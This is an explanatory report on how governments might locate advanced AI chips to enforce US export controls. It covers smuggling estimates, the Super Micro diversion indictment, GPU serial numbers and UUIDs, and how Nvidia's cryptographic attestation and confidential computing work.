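# Tracking AI chips: serial numbers, secure GPUs and export controls

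## Why do governments want to know where AI chips are?

An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw video-game images. GPUs also suit neural networks because they can do thousands of small multiplications at the same time. Other AI chips, such as Google's TPU, are custom designs for AI work. Nvidia, a US company, is the leading designer of AI chips.

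Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The aim, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to prevent adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI. Chips are easier to control than software, which can be emailed across a border, because they are physical goods from a handful of factories and a government can at least hope to count them.

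Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give another reason to want this information: if states ever agree to limit advanced AI, each will need a way to check on the others' chips.

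### From the designer to the data centre

A finished AI chip is a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, in a package with fast memory. It can't work until an assembler mounts it on a circuit board that supplies power and connections. The board goes into a server, a computer in a flat metal case that slides into a rack. A common AI server holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors and network cards. Nvidia also sells whole racks as single machines, each with up to 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A data centre is a building full of these racks, with the electricity and cooling to run them.

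The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts now use as a unit of computing power. Nvidia designs it, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes the chip can take from there. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo, HPE or Super Micro, and others buy through distributors, only a few of which are large. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered across the world. By the time an H100 is running in a Malaysian data centre, for example, it may have had four or five owners.

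Nvidia knows which server builder bought a chip, the builder knows the distributor, and the distributor knows the reseller, but none of them needs to know the whole chain. Sales records are also a poor guide to where the chips are. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, an opinion piece (Caro, 2026), points out that Nvidia booked 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while less than 2% came from shipments to Singapore. Nvidia explained that customers centralise their invoicing there, which is an ordinary business practice and not proof of smuggling.

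The US government also has incomplete information about where chips are. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which list quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these add up past shipments and do not show what is in a building today. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that most AI chips that US companies sell abroad come from factories outside the United States, so US officers have fewer chances to notice a diversion or step in. (Diversion means moving a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow.) A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia never passes through an American port. If a reseller then trucks it to a different warehouse and sells it again, the only record may be the reseller's own.

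### What the US rules restrict

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They are not a complete ban. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for the Chinese market. In late May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received one.

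Three terms from export law come up often. A *licence* is permission from BIS for a particular export, usually to a named buyer for a stated purpose. The *end user* is the person or organisation that will use the chip, as opposed to the distributors and freight companies that handle it on the way. A *re-export* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. US rules cover re-exports, so a company in Malaysia that sends a restricted Nvidia server on to China without a licence breaks US law even if the server was never in the US.

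Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A company must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is also liable, but to enforce the rules against it, BIS may need company records or an inspection in a country where it has no authority of its own. BIS has limited resources for this work, and the administration asked Congress for $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not be enough.

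### How many chips are smuggled

Tavenner, writing for CSET in October 2026, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but she does not say whose estimate it is. The best match is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

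Epoch AI estimated the figure of 466,000 smuggled chips indirectly, from both the supply side and the demand side, reasoning that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

Its researchers estimated the departures by starting with public allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips. They lowered this figure because many of the claims are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They estimated the arrivals by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling the chips is not illegal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. The ranges for this second estimate are very wide, with 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips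 a year. A computer then drew values from all these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

Epoch AI states its main result in H100-equivalents, which count chips by computing power, so one newer B200 counts as more than two H100s. The estimate based on departures has a median of about 530,000, and the one based on arrivals about 700,000. Combining them gives a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

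The detection rate and the list of allegations behind Epoch AI's estimate of chip diversion both deserve suspicion. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion has been detected, a guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and the suspicions about a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list of allegations. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, with a lower bound of zero.

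Other analysts have reached similar totals. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, put the figure for 2024 alone at somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI sets the three side by side, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate (number of chips) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
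|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | takes the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI took the design of its grey-market calculation, and several of its ranges, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

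Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records and corporate data and also found signs of transshipment through Southeast Asia, along with purchases by universities.

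Large-scale smuggling is about as well established as a hidden trade can be, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about five. These totals also leave out chips that stay abroad while Chinese companies use them over the internet, which US rules generally permit. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Knowing where chips are would help with the smuggled ones but not the remotely used ones, because a rented chip in Malaysia would be at the location listed in its paperwork.

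### Nvidia's two accounts

For a long time, Nvidia's public position was that there was no chip diversion to find. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he based this partly on the hardware's bulk, saying that a Grace Blackwell system, a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. He also said that buyers monitored themselves very carefully because they wanted to keep their access to Nvidia's products.

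Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary, contradicted him before Congress that same year. "It's happening," Quartz quotes Kessler as saying. "It's a fact." Weight wouldn't prevent smuggling either, because a cargo plane can carry two tons. Epoch AI's list includes a student with six chips, but nearly all the volume in it comes from companies that allegedly bought servers by the thousand and moved them as commercial freight.

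At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said that Nvidia sells to computer companies, which sell to data centres and clouds, and that "there are sources of leakages" along this "complicated and vast" chain (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way.

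Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. That may well be true, and it closely fits the legal standard, since a seller's liability for a reseller's conduct depends on what the seller knew. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". After that testimony, the dispute between Nvidia and its critics is less about whether chips are smuggled than about who should have to find them, and how.

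### Keys, signatures, certificates and firmware

One possible way to locate a chip is to query it directly. This works only if the response is hard to fake, and the methods for making it so come from ordinary computer security.

A *secret key* is a very large random number that one party keeps to itself. In the systems used to identify hardware, it has a matching *public key*, which anyone may see. The two are mathematically linked, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

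A *digital signature* is a number that a device computes from a message and its secret key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the matching public key can check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if someone changes any character in the message, and nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes. A valid signature shows only that something holding the secret key signed those exact words. A chip in Shenzhen could validly sign the sentence "I am in Kuala Lumpur". If a thief copied the key out of the chip, another machine could sign in its place.

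A public key is just a number and doesn't show whose it is. A *certificate* is a short statement that identifies the owner, such as "this public key belongs to the chip with this serial number", which a trusted party, usually the manufacturer, has signed with its own secret key. To check a message from a chip, an inspector uses the manufacturer's public key to check the certificate, then the chip's public key to check the message. The manufacturer must guard its secret key, because anyone who stole it could issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

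*Firmware* is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and runs its basic functions. On an AI chip, the firmware helps determine what the chip reports about itself. Someone who could replace it with their own version might make a genuine chip sign false reports with its genuine key. Manufacturers therefore sign their firmware too, and a chip with the right protections checks that signature before running the code.

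## What identifies an individual chip, and how far can a serial number be trusted?

Current data-centre GPUs already carry several numbers that distinguish units of the same model. The server, the circuit board and the silicon each have their own, so anyone tracing an H100 first has to find out which number the paperwork lists.

### Servers, boards and dies

A company that builds eight-GPU servers, such as Super Micro, gives each server a serial number, prints it on a label and usually also stores it in memory on the motherboard. Each H100 inside sits on its own small circuit board, called a module, and Nvidia gives every module a serial number. The eight modules plug into a larger board, which has its own serial number. One server therefore has at least ten serial numbers, not counting those of its ordinary processors and network cards. A board's label may also show a part number, but thousands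 of boards share that number because it identifies the model.

Nvidia also stores the module's serial number in the InfoROM, a small memory on the board that keeps its contents when the power is off. A user can display the number with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with Nvidia's driver (the software that lets a computer operate the GPU). The tool's manual describes the serial number as globally unique, "immutable" and identical to the one on the board's label. The tool also displays a longer number, the UUID (universally unique identifier), which the manual also calls immutable but which doesn't appear on any label.

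Unlike the serial number, which stays with the board, the UUID stays with the chip. Nvidia publishes much of its driver's source code, and that code computes the UUID from a 64-bit number in the chip's fuses, microscopic links that the factory sets permanently. Nvidia's programming library has a function that finds a GPU by its board's serial number, but Nvidia now advises programmers to use the UUID, because one board can hold more than one GPU.

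"The chip" can be ambiguous because one package can contain several *dies*, or single pieces of silicon. Nvidia's B200 has two. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU, has four base dies with eight computing dies on top. By default, AMD's Linux driver uses the serial number of one base die as the unique ID of the whole GPU.

For an Nvidia system, the main identifiers compare as follows. The holder is whoever physically has the machine, lawfully or not.

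| Identifier | Who assigns it | How to read it | Must the machine be on? | Can the holder change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the server | Server builder | By eye | No | Yes, with a new sticker |
| Server serial number in memory | Server builder | With software | Yes | Often, with ordinary maintenance tools |
| Label on the GPU board | Nvidia | By eye, after opening the server | No | Yes, with a new sticker |
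| Board serial number in the InfoROM | Nvidia | With nvidia-smi | Yes | Not with normal customer tools, but perhaps by rewriting or replacing the memory |
| UUID, computed from a number in the fuses | Nvidia | With nvidia-smi | Yes | Not in the chip itself, but altered software can display a false one |

### Reading the number with software

Reading a serial number from memory is harder to fool than reading a sticker, because the machine has to work and contain something that behaves like a GPU. It's also quicker, because a data-centre operator can collect the serial numbers of thousands of GPUs over a network without opening any cases. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, which can gather an inventory even if the main operating system has crashed.

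However, the inspector sees only what the software displays. Somebody with full control of a server can replace nvidia-smi with a program that prints any number, or alter the driver underneath it. This takes some skill but no special equipment. Nvidia's manual calls the number "immutable", meaning that the number stored in the device should not change, but software can still misreport it.

AMD's arrangement is similar. According to the documentation for its Linux driver, the driver reads a product serial number from a memory chip on the board, but only on certain server cards. The driver also reports a unique ID that stays the same when the card moves to another machine. An administrator could falsify the display of either number, as on an Nvidia system.

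Amazon designs an AI chip called Trainium, which it mainly rents out through its cloud business. The chip's driver also provides a serial number for each device, but Amazon keeps the hardware in its own data centres, so customers never see the label. Amazon also has its own inventory. Record-keeping is simpler for a regulator because there is no chain of resellers, but the regulator would still depend on Amazon's records and on software that Amazon runs.

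### How repairs and resale break the record

Suppose an export filing lists a server by the number on its case. A year later, one of the server's eight GPUs fails and a technician replaces the module. The server's number still matches the filing, but the new GPU has a different serial number and UUID. The broken module may go back to the manufacturer or to a repair shop that fixes and sells it, and the filing doesn't help anyone find it.

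If a server's motherboard fails, the replacement does not automatically hold the server's old serial number, so someone has to write it in. Super Micro's management software has a command for editing this kind of stored information. Such tools have ordinary uses, but a dishonest owner could also use them to change a serial number, which is one reason the number in a server's memory is weak evidence of its identity.

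Resellers can also take a server apart. The GPU modules account for most of its value, so a reseller could remove all eight and leave an empty case whose label still matches the export paperwork. An inspector with a list of module serial numbers could detect this by opening the case, but not if the chips had been moved to new boards. Chinese workshops have moved chips this way with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, taking the processor off its original board and soldering it to one with more memory. The UUID moves with the chip because it comes from the fuses, while the serial number stays with the old board.

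A useful record would therefore list the server, board and chip numbers together and note each repair. A government that had only one of the three numbers could lose track of a chip even if nobody lied to it.

### United States v. Liaw

In the best-documented case of relabelling, prosecutors say the defendants did not need to touch a chip's internal numbers at all. The charges became public in March 2026 through the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which cautions that every fact it describes is an allegation. It named three men:

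- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office.
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the same day that the three were associated with the company. Supermicro is not a defendant.

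According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents led the manufacturer's compliance staff to believe that Company-1 was the end user. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence for these exports.

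Prosecutors say Company-1 spent roughly $2.5 billion on the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Press reports usually give that figure as the size of the smuggling scheme. The Justice Department says at least $510 million worth of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it does not give a total for the whole period.

Company-1 then had to account for servers that it no longer had. The indictment alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The dummies, in the right boxes, were meant to pass for the real servers when the manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025.

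Some of the same dummies were used again in an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Prosecutors say that beforehand, Sun and another broker unpacked them in a rented warehouse, removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, stuck these on the dummies and their boxes, and packed the dummies back into the manufacturer's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun allegedly also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

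The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it. But an inspector who only compares stickers with a list will accept a metal box with the right sticker. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors inspect the labels for tampering, check that the equipment works, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with names submitted in advance.

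Switching on a sample of the servers would have exposed these dummies immediately. A better-prepared smuggler could keep a few working machines with altered software for the inspector to test, so the check would make cheating harder but not impossible. Attestation, in which the chip signs its answer with a secret key, is a stronger check because faking the display would not produce a valid signature.

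### What has been proved since

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne lists four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro ended its relationship with Sun earlier in 2026 and has said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

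The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or anything against Liaw. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang had not appeared in court by October.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide who was really ordering, and the Justice Department says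 one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a news summary produced with AI tools, describes allegations that the manufacturer's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. If that is right, the servers could have had genuine labels, serial numbers and invoice, with only the customer's name false. Inspecting the hardware at the time of sale would not have revealed the problem.

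The new charges also complicate the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions may count some servers twice, because it lists the Super Micro case and Megaspeed separately.

### What a matching number is worth

When an inspector finds a serial number that matches the export record, the match supports the claim that the chip is the recorded unit but can't prove it. Anyone who has handled the box, read the invoice or seen a photograph of the label can copy the number.

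A serial number also doesn't show where a chip is. The number stays the same if the chip moves from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, and an operator can email a list of serial numbers from anywhere. It doesn't show who owns the chip either, because it doesn't change when the chip is resold. A chip register, a central record of chips and their owners, could track ownership only if each new owner reported the purchase.

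Serial numbers are more useful for tracing a diverted GPU to its first buyer. If investigators recover the GPU in working order, they can still read the numbers in its InfoROM and fuses, even if someone has scraped off the label. The maker can then identify the first buyer if it kept the records. If the same number turns up in two places at once, at least one of the two is false.

How much a matching serial number proves depends on who would gain from faking it. A smuggler has a strong reason to put the right number on a box in the warehouse where the chip is supposed to be, but hardly anyone would gain from putting it on a chip in a Chinese data centre. A match in the data centre is therefore much better evidence of where the chip went.

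## How does a chip prove its identity with cryptography?

A secret key is harder to imitate than a serial number because a chip can prove it holds the key without revealing the key or anything else that would help an eavesdropper pose as the chip later. AI chips use such keys for *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware state, and a remote party checks the signature.

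Nertney (2023) describes the procedure for the H100 in an Nvidia white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, independently reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU and reading the public parts of the driver code. A single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, goes through the same steps as the Hopper-generation H100, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

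### The key in the fuses

Every H100 has its own pair of keys. Nvidia burns the secret one, the *device key*, into the chip's fuses during manufacture. According to Nertney, Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the secret one, though outsiders can't verify that the copies are destroyed. The number behind a GPU's UUID is also in the fuses, but ordinary software can read that number and not the device key. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one small security processor inside the GPU can access the device key.

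Nvidia also issues a certificate for each device key, as part of a chain of five. The first is Nvidia's root certificate. The other four cover, in order, the GPU model, the system that gives new chips their identities, the individual chip, and the key that signs the chip's reports. Each of these four is signed with the key from the certificate before it. This lets Nvidia keep its most valuable key locked away and use lesser keys for daily work.

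A person checking a chip starts at the bottom of the chain and works up to the root certificate. The server's driver supplies a copy of that certificate, but the checking software ignores it and uses a copy it already has. Otherwise, someone who controls the server could create a fake root certificate and build a false chain from it.

The GPU signs reports with a second key, the *attestation key*, rather than with the device key itself. Each time it fully resets, the GPU produces this key by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, and it uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. The attestation key stays the same from one reset to the next unless the measured firmware changes.

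### Starting up with the right firmware

To keep altered firmware from signing false reports, the H100 starts by running a small piece of permanent code built into the silicon. That code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on until the GPU is ready. Some boards have a separate security microcontroller that also checks the first piece. If a signature is wrong, the GPU does not run the firmware. This is *verified start-up*, which manufacturers usually call secure boot. The permanent code is the *root of trust*, since nothing earlier can check it.

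An old version of Nvidia's firmware with a flaw that Nvidia has since fixed still passes a signature check. The GPU therefore also *measures* its firmware by computing a hash of each component and storing the result for its report. A hash is a short number that changes if any part of the component changes. Nvidia publishes signed lists of the hashes that each version should produce, called *reference values*, or "golden measurements" in Nvidia's documents.

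Outsiders cannot inspect much of this machinery. It is unclear even which security processor writes the report. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia named one in a conference talk and another in its patents. They concluded that the discrepancy does not affect security, because both processors are inside the part of the chip that the design trusts. Still, it shows how far outsiders are from being able to audit the system line by line.

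### A worked example

Suppose that Mei, an engineer at a hospital in Singapore, wants to analyse patient records on an H100 that she rents from Straits Cloud, an imaginary company in Malaysia. Her software runs in a protected part of the server's ordinary processor, where Straits Cloud's staff cannot read it. (The processor has its own attestation, from Intel or AMD, which she has already checked.) Before sending any records to the GPU, she wants to know that it is real. Nertney divides the exchange into 30 steps, but it comes down to these:

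1. Mei's software picks a new random number of at least 128 bits, which has so many possible values that nobody can guess it or prepare an answer in advance.
2. The software sends the number to the GPU. Straits Cloud may see it on the way, which does no harm.
3. The GPU puts the random number into a report along with 64 records of measurements, and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. Mei's software sends the report, the certificates and the random number to a verifier, in this case Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
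5. The verifier checks that the number in the report is the one Mei chose. It also rejects the request if it has already processed that number for that GPU in the past 24 hours.
6. It follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and asks another Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Nvidia might revoke a certificate if it learned that somebody had stolen the key.
7. It uses the public attestation key to check the signature on the report.
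8. It fetches the reference values for the firmware and driver versions named in the report, checks that these are genuine too, and compares them with the measurements.
9. It sends Mei a signed result with an expiry time. Her software checks Nvidia's signature, applies any rules of her own, and marks the GPU as ready for work.

Mei could also run the verifier herself, because Nvidia publishes the software. She would still need Nvidia's reference values and its list of revoked certificates. Stored copies would work on a machine with no internet connection, but they might be out of date.

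Straits Cloud owns the server and controls nearly everything on it, so it has plenty of opportunities to cheat:

| What Straits Cloud might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Send a report that it saved last week | The report contains the wrong random number |
| Attach a cheaper card that imitates an H100 | The card has no key that Nvidia has certified |
| Edit a genuine report on its way to Mei | The signature no longer matches |
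| Load firmware that it has altered | Nvidia's signature on the firmware is invalid, so the GPU does not run it |
| Load an old version with a known flaw | Nvidia can revoke that version's reference values, or Mei's own rules can reject it |
| Pass the request to a genuine H100 in another city | None of these checks |

The trick in the last row would not hurt Mei much. Her software and the GPU also agree on encryption keys, so nobody can read the records until they reach the GPU she has checked. She still has the genuine, protected GPU she wanted, even if it is in the wrong building, though its location would matter a great deal to an export officer.

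The dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment could not have produced a valid signature. But a smuggler who expected the test could hide a small working computer in a dummy and have it forward the request to the real server in China, which would sign it correctly. An inspector would need to rule this out, for example by timing the signed reply.

### What confidential computing is for

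Nvidia developed this procedure for customers like Mei, not for export enforcement. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever runs the machine can read it. A hospital that rents a server has to trust the cloud company's administrators not to read its data, and anyone who has broken into their accounts could read it too.

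*Confidential computing* closes that gap by running the work in a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Intel and AMD offered this first, on server processors. Their hardware isolates a customer's *virtual machine*, a software computer that shares the physical one with others, and encrypts its memory with keys the operator does not have. The H100 was the first GPU to work with this kind of system. It receives encrypted data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory, which the rest of the server cannot reach.

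Attestation comes first because encryption doesn't protect data sent to an impostor. Without attestation, Straits Cloud could attach a fake GPU that agreed on encryption keys with Mei's software and then saved everything it received. Nvidia calls attestation the "gatekeeper" for confidential computing.

This design already guards against tampering by the hardware's owner, which is why it interests people who want to track chips. Red Hat (2026), a software company that supports Nvidia's system, explains that the GPU checks its firmware to confirm that "the device owner" has not tampered with it. An export regulator would have much the same worry about the owner of a data centre in Malaysia.

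Straits Cloud wants to pass Mei's check, because otherwise she will take her business elsewhere, but a smuggler can ignore the request. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a later white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), lists two kinds of attack that the design does not try to stop. One is denial of service, which includes cutting off a GPU's power or network. The other is "sophisticated physical attacks", a serious omission when the holder may have months alone with the chip.

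### Which chips have it, and what it costs

Nvidia has built some form of firmware check into its data-centre GPUs since the V100 of 2017. The next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. According to Nvidia, the on-chip root of trust and the measured start-up arrived with Hopper. Nvidia released confidential computing on the H100 as a preview in July 2023 and later made it generally available for single GPUs with version 12.4 of CUDA, its programming software.

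Blackwell also supports confidential mode. In May 2026 Red Hat still described the Rubin generation as "in the future", but Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Rubin alongside Hopper and Blackwell and describes a version that covers a whole 72-GPU rack. Nvidia's release notes also give the firmware versions that confidential mode needs on the H800 and H20, two slower Hopper chips that Nvidia designed for China under earlier versions of the US rules. Chips that went to China legally can therefore sign reports too.

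Confidential mode is off by default, and Nertney calls the off setting "standard H100 operation". To turn it on, an administrator changes a setting and resets the GPU. The server also needs a recent Intel or AMD processor with matching features. The device key is in the fuses even if nobody uses it.

A GPU can sometimes sign a report without being in confidential mode. Nvidia's current attestation software has separate instructions for GPUs with the mode on and off. Attestation with the mode off matters more to a regulator, since most chips run that way. Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, can attest GPUs in ordinary mode, but only from Blackwell onwards. Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, a setup guide, says that the service supports Hopper "without attestation". So although existing H100s and H200s have device keys, they are harder to include in routine identity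 checks than their successors.

How much confidential mode slows a chip depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protections on and off, using one server with eight B200s. With the protections on, running a finished model was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but often 30–40% slower with standard settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid both work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if customers think the slowdown is small, but they published the high figures too. Nvidia also reports "minimal performance overheads" from its own test on Blackwell.

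Almost all the slowdown comes from communication. The GPU calculates at full speed, but every command from the ordinary processor has to pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 16 microseconds per command with the protections on and 3.5 without. A program that sends the GPU many small commands incurs this delay each time. In one artificial test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protections on. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training is a harder case because the GPUs constantly exchange results with each other, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic too, while Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves it unencrypted.

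The two researchers did not measure how much attestation slows a GPU, so none of these figures applies to it. Signing a report is brief and might happen once a day. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence's checks daily or on request. A regulator that only wanted to know which chips were responding would have no reason to encrypt their work. Anyone who objected that tracking would slow AI training by a tenth would be confusing attestation with encryption.

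### AMD, Google and Caliptra

AMD's server processors can sign reports with keys unique to each chip, and many customers of Nvidia's system rely on them for the processor's half of the check. These reports don't identify an AMD GPU such as the MI300X. The processor and the GPU are separate devices, and each needs its own key and certificate, so a valid report from one doesn't prove that the other is genuine.

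For years, Google has checked its servers' firmware with Titan, a security chip it designed. It also rents out machines with Nvidia GPUs and confidential computing. CENSUS, a security company, tested some with H100s and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. The test used Intel's and Nvidia's verifiers, so the result is evidence about Nvidia's GPUs on Google's premises, not about Google's TPUs. For TPUs in Google's own data centres, a regulator could also ask Google for its records, as with Amazon's Trainium.

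*Caliptra* is an attempt to give different companies' chips a common root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Caliptra is a small block of circuitry that designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU or network card. The block holds a secret unique to the chip, measures the first firmware to run, and produces keys that can sign the measurements. Nvidia's own security processors do roughly the same job in the H100.

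The main difference is that anyone can read Caliptra's design. Independent engineers can look for mistakes in it, which Gu and colleagues could do only indirectly with the H100. A buyer still has to trust that the factory made the published design and handled the keys properly. A shared design would also let a regulator write one set of rules for several makers' chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by Ansari (2026), describes a proposal to build a separate processor, based on Caliptra or a similar open design called OpenTitan, that would enforce limits on an AI chip. This would take much more than a root of trust like Caliptra, which only establishes what a chip is and what firmware it started with. Nobody has yet built such a processor for sale.

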